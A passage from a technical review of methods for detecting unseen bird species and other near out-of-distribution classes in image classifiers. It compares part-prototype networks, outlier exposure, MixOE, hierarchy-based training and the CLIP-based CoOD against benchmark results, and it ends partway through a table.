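Other part-based detectors have better published results, but several of those results come only from far inputs. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, designed a part-prototype network that can decline to name a class. For each prototype $j$, PIP-Net computes a presence score $a_j$ between 0 and 1, which is the strongest match anywhere in the image. The score of class $c$ is

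$$o_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\, a_j, \qquad w_{c,j} \ge 0.$$

If the picture contains none of the relevant parts, every class score is close to zero, and the network abstains. A softmax can't abstain in this way, but Nauta and colleagues need one during training, so they first transform each class score $o_c$ into $\log(o_c^2 + 1)$, which keeps a score of zero at zero. At test time they use the untransformed scores.

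They trained PIP-Net on three datasets, one with 37 cat and dog breeds, one with the 200 CUB species and one with 196 car models. They then tested each network on the other two datasets, with a separate threshold for each class. The FPR95 was:

| Known classes | Pets as unknown | Birds as unknown | Cars as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

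Nauta and colleagues say PIP-Net is designed for open-set recognition, but these tests never hold out a bird species or a dog breed. The closest examples are a few pictures in Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*. The pet network scores pictures without animals at zero, but gives low positive scores to animals outside its classes. A water buffalo, for instance, gets a few points because it resembles a black dog.

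An unseen warbler would presumably get many more. Each part it shares with a known species adds to that species' score, and no part can lower the score because the weights can't be negative. A fair test would also need a network with different pretraining, since the bird network was trained on iNaturalist's species photographs before it was trained on CUB.

Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, instead add part detectors to a finished classifier. Each detector is a small filter $k_i$, which they train to respond strongly at exactly one place in every training image. For a new image, they take its strongest response $H_i(x)$ and compare it with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the responses in training:

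$$C_i(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(H_i(x) - \mu_i)/\sigma_i}}$$

The average of the $C_i$ is the confidence that the image is familiar. It measures similarity instead of distance, but the reasoning is the same as with prototypes, since a familiar image should contain the parts that the detectors learned.

In one version, four or six detectors serve the whole dataset. In the other, each class has its own four or six. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-50 trained on all 200 CUB species, with Caltech-101 (photographs of 101 kinds of object) and Stanford Cars as the unknown images. They trained each set of detectors three times. The table gives the mean AUROC and standard deviation:

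| Detector | Caltech-101 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| 4 detectors for all birds | 91.8% ± 3.3 | 97.9% ± 1.8 |
| 6 detectors for all birds | 93.7% ± 0.4 | 99.1% ± 0.1 |
| 4 detectors per species | 93.6% ± 0.3 | 94.4% ± 3.9 |
| 6 detectors per species | 93.1% ± 2.0 | 97.5% ± 1.6 |

All the AUROCs are high, but only one of the eight part-based results beats the softmax score, and only by 0.3 points. Caltech-101 also contains some birds, which makes it a slightly flawed far test. The spread between runs reaches 3.9 points even though only the detectors changed and not the classifier, so a single figure like the 69.1% for ProtoPNet could be off by several points.

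Six detectors shared by all species are enough to recognise a car as unfamiliar. But training rewards them for finding parts that every bird in CUB has, such as a head or legs. Held-out species have those parts too, so there is little reason to expect this version to flag them as unfamiliar.

In a second experiment, Xu-Darme and colleagues increasingly blurred the CUB test photographs and recorded the average confidence, which should fall as the blur increases. On ResNet-50 it rose, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 between blur and confidence in all four versions. A score that rises as detail disappears can hardly depend on the small markings that separate species. On VGG19 the confidence fell as expected, so the problem depends on the classifier as well as the detectors.

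### Tests with closer classes

The same group extended the class-specific version into a method called CODE, which Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*. It computes a confidence for every class and weights it by the classifier's probability for that class:

$$C(x) = \sum_c p_c\, C^{(c)}(x)$$

The weighting helps when the classifier gives several classes similar probabilities. It raised the AUROC on ImageNet's far group by 7 points compared with using only the most probable class.

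CODE has no test on birds, but it does have tests on near inputs. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the 2022 version of OpenOOD, and also held out some classes of a single dataset, averaging over five random splits. The AUROCs with four detectors per class were:

| Test | CODE | Highest softmax probability | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 87.8% | 86.9% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 73.9% | 80.1% | 79.9% |
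| ImageNet, near | 76.6% | 69.3% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 classes known and 4 held out | 86.7% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 known and 50 held out | 76.5% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 known and 180 held out | 62.4% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| Handwritten digits, 6 known and 4 held out | 74.7% | 96.2% | 97.5% |

Xu-Darme and colleagues consider CODE on par with most of the best methods. That is generous for the held-out classes, where it averages 75.1% and ranks tenth of the fourteen methods they compared. Its clear win over the softmax score is on ImageNet's near group, but in 2022 that group still included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which OpenOOD now counts as far. Using six detectors per class instead of four slightly raised the near result on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on CIFAR-100. The researchers also noticed redundant parts in CODE, and explain that adding detectors makes it harder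 for each one to settle on a separate place.

The digits are the most striking case, because unseen digits are easy to detect with the softmax score, yet CODE does more than 20 points worse. Different digits consist of similar strokes, so an unseen digit may well contain most of the parts that the detectors respond to. If so, unseen birds with heads and wings similar to those of known birds would be hard to detect for the same reason.

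*Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes HPnet, an earlier relative of ProtoPNet that arranges prototypes in a tree. One set separates broad categories such as animals, vehicles and weapons, and further sets separate the classes within each category. A forklift can then count as a "novel vehicle" if it matches the vehicle prototypes but belongs to none of the known vehicle classes. In the paper's example, the forklift's wheel is the strongest evidence that it is a vehicle. The wheel helps place the forklift in the right category, but it also makes the forklift resemble the known vehicles.

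Hase and colleagues trained HPnet on 15 ImageNet classes and held out 15 others from the same broad categories. Among vehicles, they trained on ambulances, pickups and sports cars, and held out cabs, forklifts, tractors and mountain bikes. These are near classes, although a tractor differs from a sports car far more than one warbler does from another. Their test is cleaner than the bird test in one respect, because they avoided using a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which would already have learned the held-out classes.

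To tell novel classes from familiar ones, they trained a logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier, on HPnet's logits. For vehicles, it learned from the known classes and three of the novel ones, and they tested it on the fourth, repeating this until every novel class had been the test class once. Half of the test images were familiar, so guessing would give 50%. The accuracies, averaged over all the categories and over five networks, were:

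| Method | Ordinary training | Training with added noise images |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest probability | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| Logistic regression on the logits | 74.8% | 73.7% |

The noise images are random pixels, and the network should assign equal probability to every class when it sees them. They didn't improve the detection of novel classes, which is unsurprising because a photograph of a cab or a revolver looks nothing like random pixels.

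The 73.7% is an accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the 69.1% AUROC for birds. If the scores for known and novel classes followed bell curves of equal width and the cut-off was the best possible, it would correspond to an AUROC of about 82%. It also wasn't obtained by measuring distance to the nearest prototype. HPnet's logits are weighted sums of similarities to prototypes, so those similarities contain some information about novelty, but the researchers needed examples of other novel classes to extract it. A plain threshold on the highest probability was barely better than guessing.

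The figure also covers only one of the two decisions needed to label an image "novel vehicle". HPnet first has to place the image in the right broad category, which it did for 62.2% of the novel images, compared with about 17% by chance. If the two kinds of error are independent and the accuracy of 73.7% applies to novel images alone, fewer than half would get the right label. In the first step, for example, HPnet classified a revolver as an everyday object with a probability of 99.2%, although weapons was one of its categories.

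### Successors that use components

The newer part prototypes of Zhu and colleagues and of Lin and Wright are more distinct than ProtoPNet's. That might help a detector spot unfamiliar species, but better scores on known species don't establish that it does.

*Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (Dreyer, 2024) compares the concepts behind a prediction with the combination of concepts typical of the predicted class, and treats a large deviation as a sign of an outlier. The method works on an already trained classifier, and its tests on OOD samples include the CUB bird dataset.

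CoOD, a 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, departs further from ProtoPNet. A large language model lists the visible components of each class, and an image-and-text model finds them in the picture. CoOD then blurs everything except one component, embeds the result and scores how well it matches the embedding of the component's name. The prototypes are therefore phrases, and the method needs no training. A second score measures whether the components are arranged as in stored images of known classes. In the paper's example, the first score separates a bucket from a basket by the surface of its body, while the second rejects a cup because its handle is in the wrong place.

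Liu and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why many parts should be better than one. In the model, a detector counts how many of $n$ expected parts it finds, and each part is present independently with probability $\psi_{\text{in}}$ in known images and $\psi_{\text{out}}$ in unknown ones. The counts then have means of $n\psi$ and variances of $n\psi(1-\psi)$. For a very similar unknown class, with $\psi_{\text{in}} = 0.9$ and $\psi_{\text{out}} = 0.8$, a normal approximation gives an FPR95 of 67% with 10 parts and 36% with 40. More parts help because small differences add up, as long as the parts provide separate evidence.

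The derivation also shows that the false positive rate rises when components tend to appear together. This is a problem for a network like ProtoPNet, whose ten prototypes for the western grebe included five necks, because five necks provide little more evidence than one. The nearest-prototype distance keeps only the best match, so it doesn't add up evidence from different parts. Adding prototypes to a detector that uses this distance can only reduce an image's distance or leave it unchanged, whether or not the bird is known.

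Liu and colleagues report that CoOD reduces the false positive rate by about 55% on a fine-grained CUB benchmark. If a detector accepts 80% of unseen birds, a 55% relative reduction would lower that to 36%, and a reduction of 55 percentage points would lower it to 25%. Either would be a large improvement on the estimate for ProtoPNet, although an image-and-text model may have been trained on many of the "unseen" species and their names.

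## Other tests that hold out species

The result of a held-out test depends on which species the researchers remove. CUB has eight species whose English names end in "gull". If a researcher removes all eight, the detector has to notice a kind of bird it has never seen. If the researcher removes only three, each of them still has five known relatives, and the detector may have to notice a dark ring around the bill. Researchers have used at least five rules for choosing the unknown classes:

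| Rule | What happens to the eight gulls | What the detector has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Random quarter of all species | about two become unknown | sometimes a close relative, sometimes a new kind of bird |
| Whole groups | all eight stay, or all eight go | a new kind of bird |
| Half of each group | about four become unknown | a new species next to known relatives |
| Shared attributes | those most like a known species go into a "hard" set | small differences in the hard set, larger ones in the easy set |
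| Steps in a taxonomy | each unknown gull is labelled by its closest known relative | differences that grow with the number of steps |

Holding out a random 50 of CUB's 200 species mixes easy and hard cases. If a held-out species comes from a group of two, the chance that its relative is among the known classes is 150/199, or about 75%. For a held-out gull, at least one other gull is almost always among them. Liu and colleagues, who grouped the species by name for their 2026 test, found 35 that belonged to no group, such as the mallard and the frigatebird. A random 50 would include about nine of these. The score therefore averages over birds with and without close relatives, in proportions that change with each draw.

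Results also depend on the number of species used in training. A training set of 150 species will usually include a closer relative of a held-out species than a training set of 74, but the detector also has more classes to tell apart. An AUROC of 79% on one split and 70% on another therefore doesn't show which detector is better.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, chose the unknown classes by how much they resemble the known ones. They used three datasets with clearly defined classes: CUB (birds), Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft. They set the difficulty using attributes that people had annotated by hand. A held-out bird species belongs in the hard split if it shares most of its attributes with some known species, and in the easy split if it shares few.

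For ImageNet, *The Semantic Shift Benchmark* (Vaze et al., 2022) takes the unknown classes from ImageNet-21K and measures their closeness to the known classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree of meanings. The hard half of this split is the SSB-hard dataset in OpenOOD's near group.

The main finding of *Open-Set Recognition* concerns the classifier. Models that were more accurate on the known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones, and the correlation was strong. A well-trained ordinary classifier could match or beat specialised methods when the researchers scored each image by its highest logit:

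$$S(x) = -\max_c \, l_c$$

Because of the minus sign, a large value means the image is unfamiliar. The highest logit keeps information that the softmax discards. With two classes, an image with logits of 10 and 8 gets the same probabilities as one with logits of 4 and 2, but its highest logit is 10 instead of 4. A logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so an image that activates few of the familiar features gets low logits for every class, even if one logit is clearly higher than the rest.

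On the hard CUB split, Wizwand's *Open-Set Recognition on CUB Semantic Shift Benchmark (Hard)* gives an AUROC of 79.3% for the highest logit and 75.5% for ARPL+, a relative of prototype learning. ARPL+ trains a point for each class that represents everything outside the class, and an image belongs to the class if it lies far from that point. Both classifiers were about equally accurate on the known species, at 86.2% and 85.9%, so accuracy can't account for the gap of nearly 4 points. Two models can differ in this way even if accuracy and AUROC are correlated across many models.

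Accuracy can still distort a comparison. If a new detector comes with a better training recipe, some of its advantage may come from the recipe, so a fair test runs the plain logit score on the same network. The finding also suggests another reason for the Fraunhofer test's weak result, since ProtoPNets were usually slightly less accurate than the same networks without prototypes.

Later gains on this benchmark have been modest. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports an AUROC 1 to 2 points above the 2021 method on the easy and hard splits of all three collections. The paper's method combines augmented images with distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. Wizwand's page lists only the two entries from 2021, so it omits this result and can't be used to measure progress since then.

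### Birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) built four tests that measure near and far unknowns on the same network. They used fine-grained collections because many near-OOD tests are ambiguous. If a classifier has learned "cat" and is then shown a leopard, one could argue that it should generalise and label it "cat". When each known class is a single species, this ambiguity disappears, because a new warbler species is not one of the warblers on the list.

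The four collections were NABirds (North American birds), a set of butterflies, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft. Each test had 90 to 200 known classes and 12 to 55 held-out ones. The researchers drew three random splits per collection. For the far test, they showed each network the images from the other three collections, so a bird classifier had to reject butterflies, cars and aircraft. All the networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, so here too some held-out birds may not have been entirely new to them.

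Several detectors, including the softmax score, ODIN and the energy score, used only a trained classifier. The energy score combines all the logits into one number. Other methods fine-tuned the classifier on additional outlier images. The simplest of these, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all known classes when given an outlier. The outliers came from WebVision, a large collection of web images, after the researchers removed 491,000 pictures related to birds, butterflies, cars or aircraft.

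The table shows the percentage of unknown images rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones, which is 100% minus FPR95. Each cell gives the near result, then the far result, both averaged here over the three splits. MixOE is the researchers' proposed method, and the table uses its better-performing version.

| Detector | Birds | Butterflies | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
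| Highest softmax probability | 22.4% / 68.7% | 32.8% / 88.5% | 56.1% / 87.4% | 21.4% / 71.2% |
| Energy | 19.2% / 77.1% | 30.6% / 95.4% | 43.8% / 99.4% | 20.3% / 83.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 21.4% / 98.0% | 31.0% / 93.4% | 52.5% / 99.9% | 20.1% / 98.8% |
| MixOE | 26.7% / 91.9% | 40.2% / 93.9% | 68.9% / 99.9% | 29.5% / 99.3% |

In all four collections, every detector rejected many more of the far images than of the near ones, so the gap isn't limited to birds, although its size varies. Held-out cars were much easier to reject than held-out birds or aircraft. Classifier accuracy doesn't explain that difference, because the standard classifiers correctly named about 90% of the known aircraft and 92% of the known cars. The correlation in *Open-Set Recognition* is across models, so it doesn't imply that a classifier's accuracy can predict how difficult a new collection will be.

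Outlier exposure raised the far result for birds from 68.7% to 98.0% but lowered the near result by about a percentage point. The bird classifier still accepted almost four in five birds of unseen species, a failure that testing only on cars and aircraft would have missed. The energy score shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

The results can also depend heavily on the random draw of classes. On aircraft, the softmax score rejected 29.9% of the near images in one split and 15.9% in another with the same number of classes. On birds, it rejected 22.6%, 22.3% and 22.3% in the three splits. The aircraft test had the fewest held-out classes, only 12, so one or two unusual aircraft models could shift its result a lot.

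The table omits distance to class prototypes because the Mahalanobis detector returned "not a number" instead of a score when Zhang and colleagues ran it. They cite an earlier report that the method has trouble with large numbers of classes. Other researchers have since computed Mahalanobis scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so this technical failure isn't evidence that distances detect new species badly.

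The paper's pictures of the embedding space do provide evidence about distances. They show a standard classifier's embeddings in two dimensions, using a projection chosen from the known classes alone. The far images occupied a fairly compact region, mostly away from the known classes. Images of held-out species were spread over a much wider area, and many lay inside or very close to a known cluster. The WebVision outliers surrounded the far images but left much of the held-out species' area uncovered, which fits the finding that training on them improved only far detection. Groups that are separate in the full space can appear to overlap in two dimensions, so the pictures support this explanation but don't prove it.

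### Mixing known images with outliers

MixOE tries to fill the uncovered area with artificial images that are partly known and partly foreign. It takes a known image $x_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$ and, in the linear version, blends them pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda\, x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\, x_{\text{out}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the method draws a new value at each training step. The version in the table above instead pastes a rectangle from one image into the other. The training target follows the same proportions:

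$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, y_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)\, u$$

Here $y_{\text{in}}$ puts all the probability on the correct class, and $u$ spreads it evenly over the $K$ known classes. The highest target probability is therefore $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/K$. With 200 classes, a blend that is 70% known bird gets a target probability of 70.15% for that bird's species, while a pure outlier gets 0.5% for every species. The network learns to become less confident gradually as the image becomes less familiar. Fixing $\lambda$ at 0 gives ordinary outlier exposure.

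The full loss adds the two tasks together:

$$\text{loss} = \text{CrsEnt}(x_{\text{in}}, y_{\text{in}}) + \beta\, \text{CrsEnt}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the mixed images. The researchers first trained a standard classifier, then fine-tuned it with this loss for ten passes through the known images, using at most 70,000 outliers. They tuned the settings on held-back WebVision images, which contained none of the test categories.

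The pasting version raised near detection by 4 points on birds, 7 on butterflies, 8 on aircraft and 13 on cars. It also beat the softmax score on far images in all four collections. Most of the alternatives improved far detection too, but they usually made near detection worse. On birds, the pasting version rejected fewer far images than outlier exposure, 91.9% against 98.0%. The gains are averages and varied between splits. In one aircraft split, the linear version rejected fewer near images than the plain softmax score, 16.5% against 18.5%.

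Some of the improvement may come from better classification. Fine-tuning with pasted images raised accuracy on the known classes by 1.1 points on average, and by 1.4 on birds. Zhang and colleagues think that blends close to a known class work as additional training examples, which would help in collections with only tens of photographs per class. They also tried mixing known images only with each other. This improved detection of near images by less and rarely helped with far ones, so the outliers contribute something beyond the mixing itself.

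When the researchers combined two older techniques, mixing among known images and ordinary outlier exposure, accuracy fell by up to 10%, and near detection could be 20 points worse than with the softmax score. They attribute this to the network getting very different targets for images that lie close together in its embedding space.

Even with MixOE, the detector accepted 73% of the held-out birds. MixOE changes how the network assigns probabilities. Its mixed images might also improve distances to prototypes by moving the embeddings of held-out birds away from the known classes, but nobody measured those distances in these tests.

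### Counting steps in the tree of life

*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why earlier tests look too favourable. Random splits contain many easy unknown classes, and the image collections are so small that researchers have to start from a pretrained network, whose training data may already include the "unknown" species. ImageNet alone has 269 wild-animal categories that could overlap with the collection Lang and colleagues used.

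That collection, iNat2021, has about 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species, mostly from amateur naturalists. It is large enough to train a network from random starting values. One network was trained on about 210,000 photographs of 745 bird species, and another on about 399,000 photographs of 1,501 insect species. Neither was trained on images of any other species.

The researchers sorted the remaining species by "hops", the number of steps up the taxonomy to an ancestor shared with the closest known species. This is a simpler relative of the taxon distance, with every step counting the same:

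| Hops | Closest known relative of the unseen species | Unseen species, bird test | Unseen species, insect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same genus | 297 | 505 |
| 2 | same family | 180 | 333 |
| 3 | same order | 170 | 99 |
| 4 | same class (birds or insects) | 94 | 88 |
| 5 | same phylum | 930 | 226 |
| 6 | same kingdom (animals) | 2,972 | 2,636 |
| 7 | none within the kingdom (plants and fungi) | 4,607 | 4,587 |

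The researchers compared three scores. The first is the highest logit, as in *Open-Set Recognition*. The second is disagreement, which measures how much the class probabilities differ among five networks trained from different random starts. The third is the distance to the nearest neighbour ($k = 1$), using embeddings of length 1. They did not test distance to class means.

All three scores improved as the unseen species became more distant, except that plants and fungi, the most distant group, were harder to recognise as unknown than unseen kinds of animal. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because the bird and insect photographs used for training had plants in the background. ProtoPNet's background prototypes raise the same concern.

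At one hop, the AUROCs for groups of five networks were as follows. The last two columns show the effect of a special training method:

| Score | Birds | Insects | Birds, special training | Insects, special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 70.1% | 78.0% | 72.7% | 79.5% |
| Disagreement | 67.0% | 74.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.1% | 72.6% | 67.8% | 76.4% |

With ordinary training, the distance score was 5 to 6 points worse than the highest logit on the nearest species, and it also came last on the farthest ones. Distances between unscaled embeddings did worse than distances between scaled ones at one hop but better at seven, so a designer who chose between them by testing on plants and fungi would pick the version that is worse at detecting a new bird of a known genus.

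Every score worked better on insects than on birds. The networks also identified known insects more accurately (82.9%) than known birds (67.4%), which fits the correlation between accuracy and detection. But the insect network had almost twice as many training photographs and a different set of species, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to mistake a very similar new class for a known one with high confidence. Similarity helps in other areas of machine learning, where a network that has learned one warbler species usually needs fewer examples to learn another. But for a detector, the same shared features make the new species look like a known one.

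Their training method tries to remove the shared features. Alongside the layer that predicts species, it adds layers that predict broader groups such as the genus, family and order. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{species}} - \lambda \sum_{t} L_t,$$

where $L_t$ is the cross-entropy for group level $t$ and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the penalty. The added layers still try to predict the groups as well as they can. The minus sign applies to the part of the network that makes the embeddings, which training pushes to make those predictions fail. The embedding should then contain what distinguishes one gull from another and less of what makes them all gulls.

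To check the effect, the researchers computed the mean embedding of each known and unseen species, which is the simplest kind of class prototype, and measured the distances between these means. The special training moved unseen species away from known species of the same genus, while training that rewarded predicting broader groups moved them closer. This is direct evidence that a training objective can change how near an unseen species lies to the known prototypes.

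The effect on detection is less clear. For single networks scored by the highest logit, training that suppressed broader groups raised the AUROC at one hop from 68.0% to 69.9% on birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% on insects. But training that encouraged the groups did almost as well, reaching 69.3% and 76.6%. If pushing related species apart were the whole explanation, the opposite training should have made detection worse. The two approaches differ more under the nearest-neighbour score. On birds, it rose from 64.1% to 65.6% when training encouraged the groups and to 67.8% when training suppressed them. On insects, it rose from 72.6% to 74.0% and 76.4%, respectively. Suppressing the groups therefore improved detection by distance more than detection by logits.

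The method consistently made more distant species harder to detect. Raising the penalty improved detection of the nearest species but lowered accuracy on the known ones, and past some point both fell. Over part of this range accuracy and detection moved in opposite directions, so the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found does not always hold.

Training on less detailed labels didn't help either. Networks trained to name species were better at detecting new genera, families and orders than networks trained to name only the broader groups. A designer who only wants to know whether a bird belongs to an unfamiliar family should still train on species if the labels exist.

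### Adding parts to class-name prototypes

The largest reported improvement on held-out birds comes from CoOD, the component-based method that Liu and colleagues published as a preprint in February 2026. Its baseline is maximum concept matching (MCM), which uses class names as prototypes. With $t_y$ as CLIP's embedding of the phrase for class $y$ and $z$ as its embedding of the photograph, MCM computes

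$$\text{MCM}(x) = \max_y \frac{e^{\langle z, t_y \rangle}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\langle z, t_{y'} \rangle}},$$

where $\langle z, t_y \rangle$ is the cosine similarity. A high value means that one known name fits the photograph better than the others.

Liu and colleagues split CUB by keeping about half of the species in each name group. Their lists contain 74 known and 126 unknown species. Of the unknown species, 91 share a group name with a known species, as the ring-billed gull does with the very similar California gull. The other 35 have no name group, but some of them have close relatives too. The red-legged kittiwake, for example, is a kind of gull, although its name doesn't show it.

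CLIP never trains on this split, so "known" only means that the species is on the list of names.

CoOD multiplies MCM's class probability by evidence about parts and adds a second score for their arrangement. The steps are:

1. A language model lists four to six visible parts for each class.
2. A heat map from CLIP locates the object, and the method crops the photograph to it.
3. Further heat maps locate the parts. They compete for each position, with the background as one of the competitors.
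4. For each part, the method blurs the rest of the picture and embeds the result. It also averages the image tokens inside the part, so that the embedding concentrates on that region.
5. It compares each embedding with the text for the part.
6. To check the arrangement, it selects four key points per part and matches them with key points in stored photographs of known classes. It then shifts, rotates and stretches one set of points to fit the other, and a poor fit lowers the score.

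A faster version, CoOD-F, does not process image regions. It keeps the embedding of the whole photograph and adds only the texts for the parts.

The table gives AUROC and FPR95 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 network without further training. For the far test, the known classes are ImageNet's and the unknown images come from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and a set of textures. NINCO is a near test for the same ImageNet classes:

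| Method | CUB species, near | ImageNet, far | NINCO, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 75.4% / 73.0% | 90.2% / 37.6% | 73.6% / 79.6% |
| CoOD-F | 92.1% / 31.7% | 95.4% / 17.9% | 74.4% / 75.6% |
| CoOD | 95.2% / 22.7% | 96.2% / 18.6% | 80.0% / 65.8% |

MCM also does worse on near classes. Its two ImageNet results make the better comparison because they use the same known classes, and AUROC falls from 90.2% on far images to 73.6% on NINCO. CoOD, however, does almost as well on CUB as on far images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known birds, it also accepts 22.7% of unknown ones, compared with 73.0% for MCM. The reduction of "about 55%" that Liu and colleagues claim probably means percentage points and refers to a variant that is also given names of imagined unknown classes, which accepted 18.4%.

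In one example, a blue grosbeak looks very much like the indigo bunting, a known species. Both are small blue songbirds, but the grosbeak has orange feathers on its wings. A score for the whole bird accepts the grosbeak as a known species, while CoOD, which uses evidence from parts, rejects it because the wing does not match.

### The jump from no parts to one

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of parts on CUB:

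| Parts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 75.4% | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| FPR95 | 73.0% | 18.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 21.3% |

Almost all the improvement comes with the first part, and the next three add less than a point of AUROC. This doesn't fit the explanation that many small differences add up, since AUROC would then rise more steadily. The researchers attribute the jump to the most noticeable part and give "bird head" as the example, but the appendix lists the single part as "body", which for a bird is close to the whole object. The experiment also used CUB's standard part annotations. If these included locations marked by people as well as part names, the method had information it would lack in practice.

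The formula raises a more serious question. For CoOD-F, the preprint gives the score as

$$\max_y \; \frac{e^{\langle z, t_y \rangle}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\langle z, t_{y'} \rangle}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{p \in P_y} e^{\langle z, t_p \rangle}}{|P_y| \sum_{p'} e^{\langle z, t_{p'} \rangle}},$$

where $P_y$ is the set of parts for class $y$ and $|P_y|$ is their number. The first fraction is MCM. For CUB, the appendix gives one list for all species, which in the four-part version is head, body, wing and legs. If the lower sum runs over the same four parts, it cancels the upper one. With similarity terms of 1.30, 1.28, 1.27 and 1.25, for example, the second fraction is 5.10/(4 × 5.10) = 1/4. It is 1/4 for every photograph and every species, so CoOD-F would rank the photographs exactly as MCM does and have the same AUROC of 75.4%. The reported value is 92.1%.

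The full method has the same problem when it uses a single part, because its part score is then a softmax over one option, which always equals 1.

The program must therefore compute something that this reading of the formula leaves out, but the preprint's notation doesn't make clear what. One possibility is that the text for each part includes the species, as in "head of a herring gull", and that the lower sum runs over the parts of all species. The parts would then work as additional prototypes for each species, which could plausibly help. Another is that the sum includes parts from a wider vocabulary.

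Other results narrow down the source of the gain but don't settle it. CoOD-F uses no cropping, part locations or stored photographs, yet it accounts for 16.7 of the 19.8 points by which CoOD beats MCM on CUB. Changing the weight of the arrangement score from 0.1 to 0.5 moved the AUROC on birds by less than half a point. Cropping and the arrangement check can therefore explain only a small part of the improvement, unless they contribute much more in the one-part experiment than elsewhere.

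That leaves the texts, which raised the AUROC by 16.7 points on CUB, where all species have the same parts, but by only 0.8 points on NINCO. One would expect the larger gain on NINCO, where the known classes range from snorkels to spiders and have different part lists. When the researchers told the language model to include rare or wrong parts for 54 ImageNet classes, the AUROC fell by only 0.1 points. Replacing the texts with visual parts, found by grouping small image regions, lowered it by just 2.4 points on CUB. The researchers read these results as showing that the method is robust, but it is unclear what the part score measures.

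The split can't explain the gain over MCM, because both methods were tested on the same birds. The 14 other detectors that Liu and colleagues tried on this network scored between 63.4% and 77.8%, so the split isn't easy. Including 35 species without a name group probably raises all the scores somewhat, and the preprint gives no separate result for the 91 species with close relatives.

No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a larger CLIP network and got 96.4%, against 77.6% for MCM, but they used the same program, so any mistake in it would affect both results. The full method is slow, processing about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for MCM and 85 for CoOD-F. A replication could start by running CoOD-F, which needs only CLIP and a list of texts, on the hard CUB split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Until someone does this,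 the 95.2% is weak evidence that using parts solves the problem of similar species.

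## Why similar classes land close to known prototypes

Nearly every detector tested on held-out birds accepted most of them as known, so one badly chosen score can't explain the failure. Researchers have found possible causes in what information the network keeps during training, how the detector reduces an embedding to one number, how varied the known classes are, and what the photographs show. Several of these causes can apply to the same network.

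### Training keeps what separates the known classes

A classifier has no reason to encode a detail that doesn't help to tell its classes apart. Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, turn this idea into a definition. If $\mu_c$ is the mean input of class $c$ and there are $K$ known classes, their semantic difference space contains every direction that can be built from differences between class means:

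$$\mathcal{S} = \text{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; \dots,\; \mu_{K-1} - \mu_K\}$$

The prototypes of two classes differ along a single direction, and those of 200 classes differ along at most 199. Long and colleagues prove that training a linear classifier drives its weights in all other directions to zero. If the known gulls differ only in the colour of their backs, a new gull with a familiar back and unfamiliar legs gets the same output as a known one.

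The proof assumes that every class follows a bell curve of the same width. A second theorem covers non-linear networks, but under conditions that real training doesn't meet, and Long and colleagues present it as a conceptual extension. Both theorems also concern the classifier's output, and a distance can change when that output doesn't. In one experiment with artificial four-dimensional data, they shifted an unknown class by four standard deviations in a direction that didn't separate the known classes. The softmax score had an AUROC of 51.4%. They didn't include distance scores in this experiment, but by calculation, the plain distance from the input to the nearest class mean would have reached about 98%. Whether a prototype detector can catch such a class therefore depends on whether the deep network removes the distinguishing detail before it produces the embedding.

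Their experiment with dogs suggests that it does. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, of which Long and colleagues used 100 for training and held out 26. One network learned all 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", next to 99 classes of other things. Another learned each breed as a class of its own. Both started from random values, so neither had seen the held-out breeds. The AUROCs for telling held-out breeds from known ones were:

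| Score | Trained with one class "dog" | Trained with 100 breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 51.4% | 74.0% |
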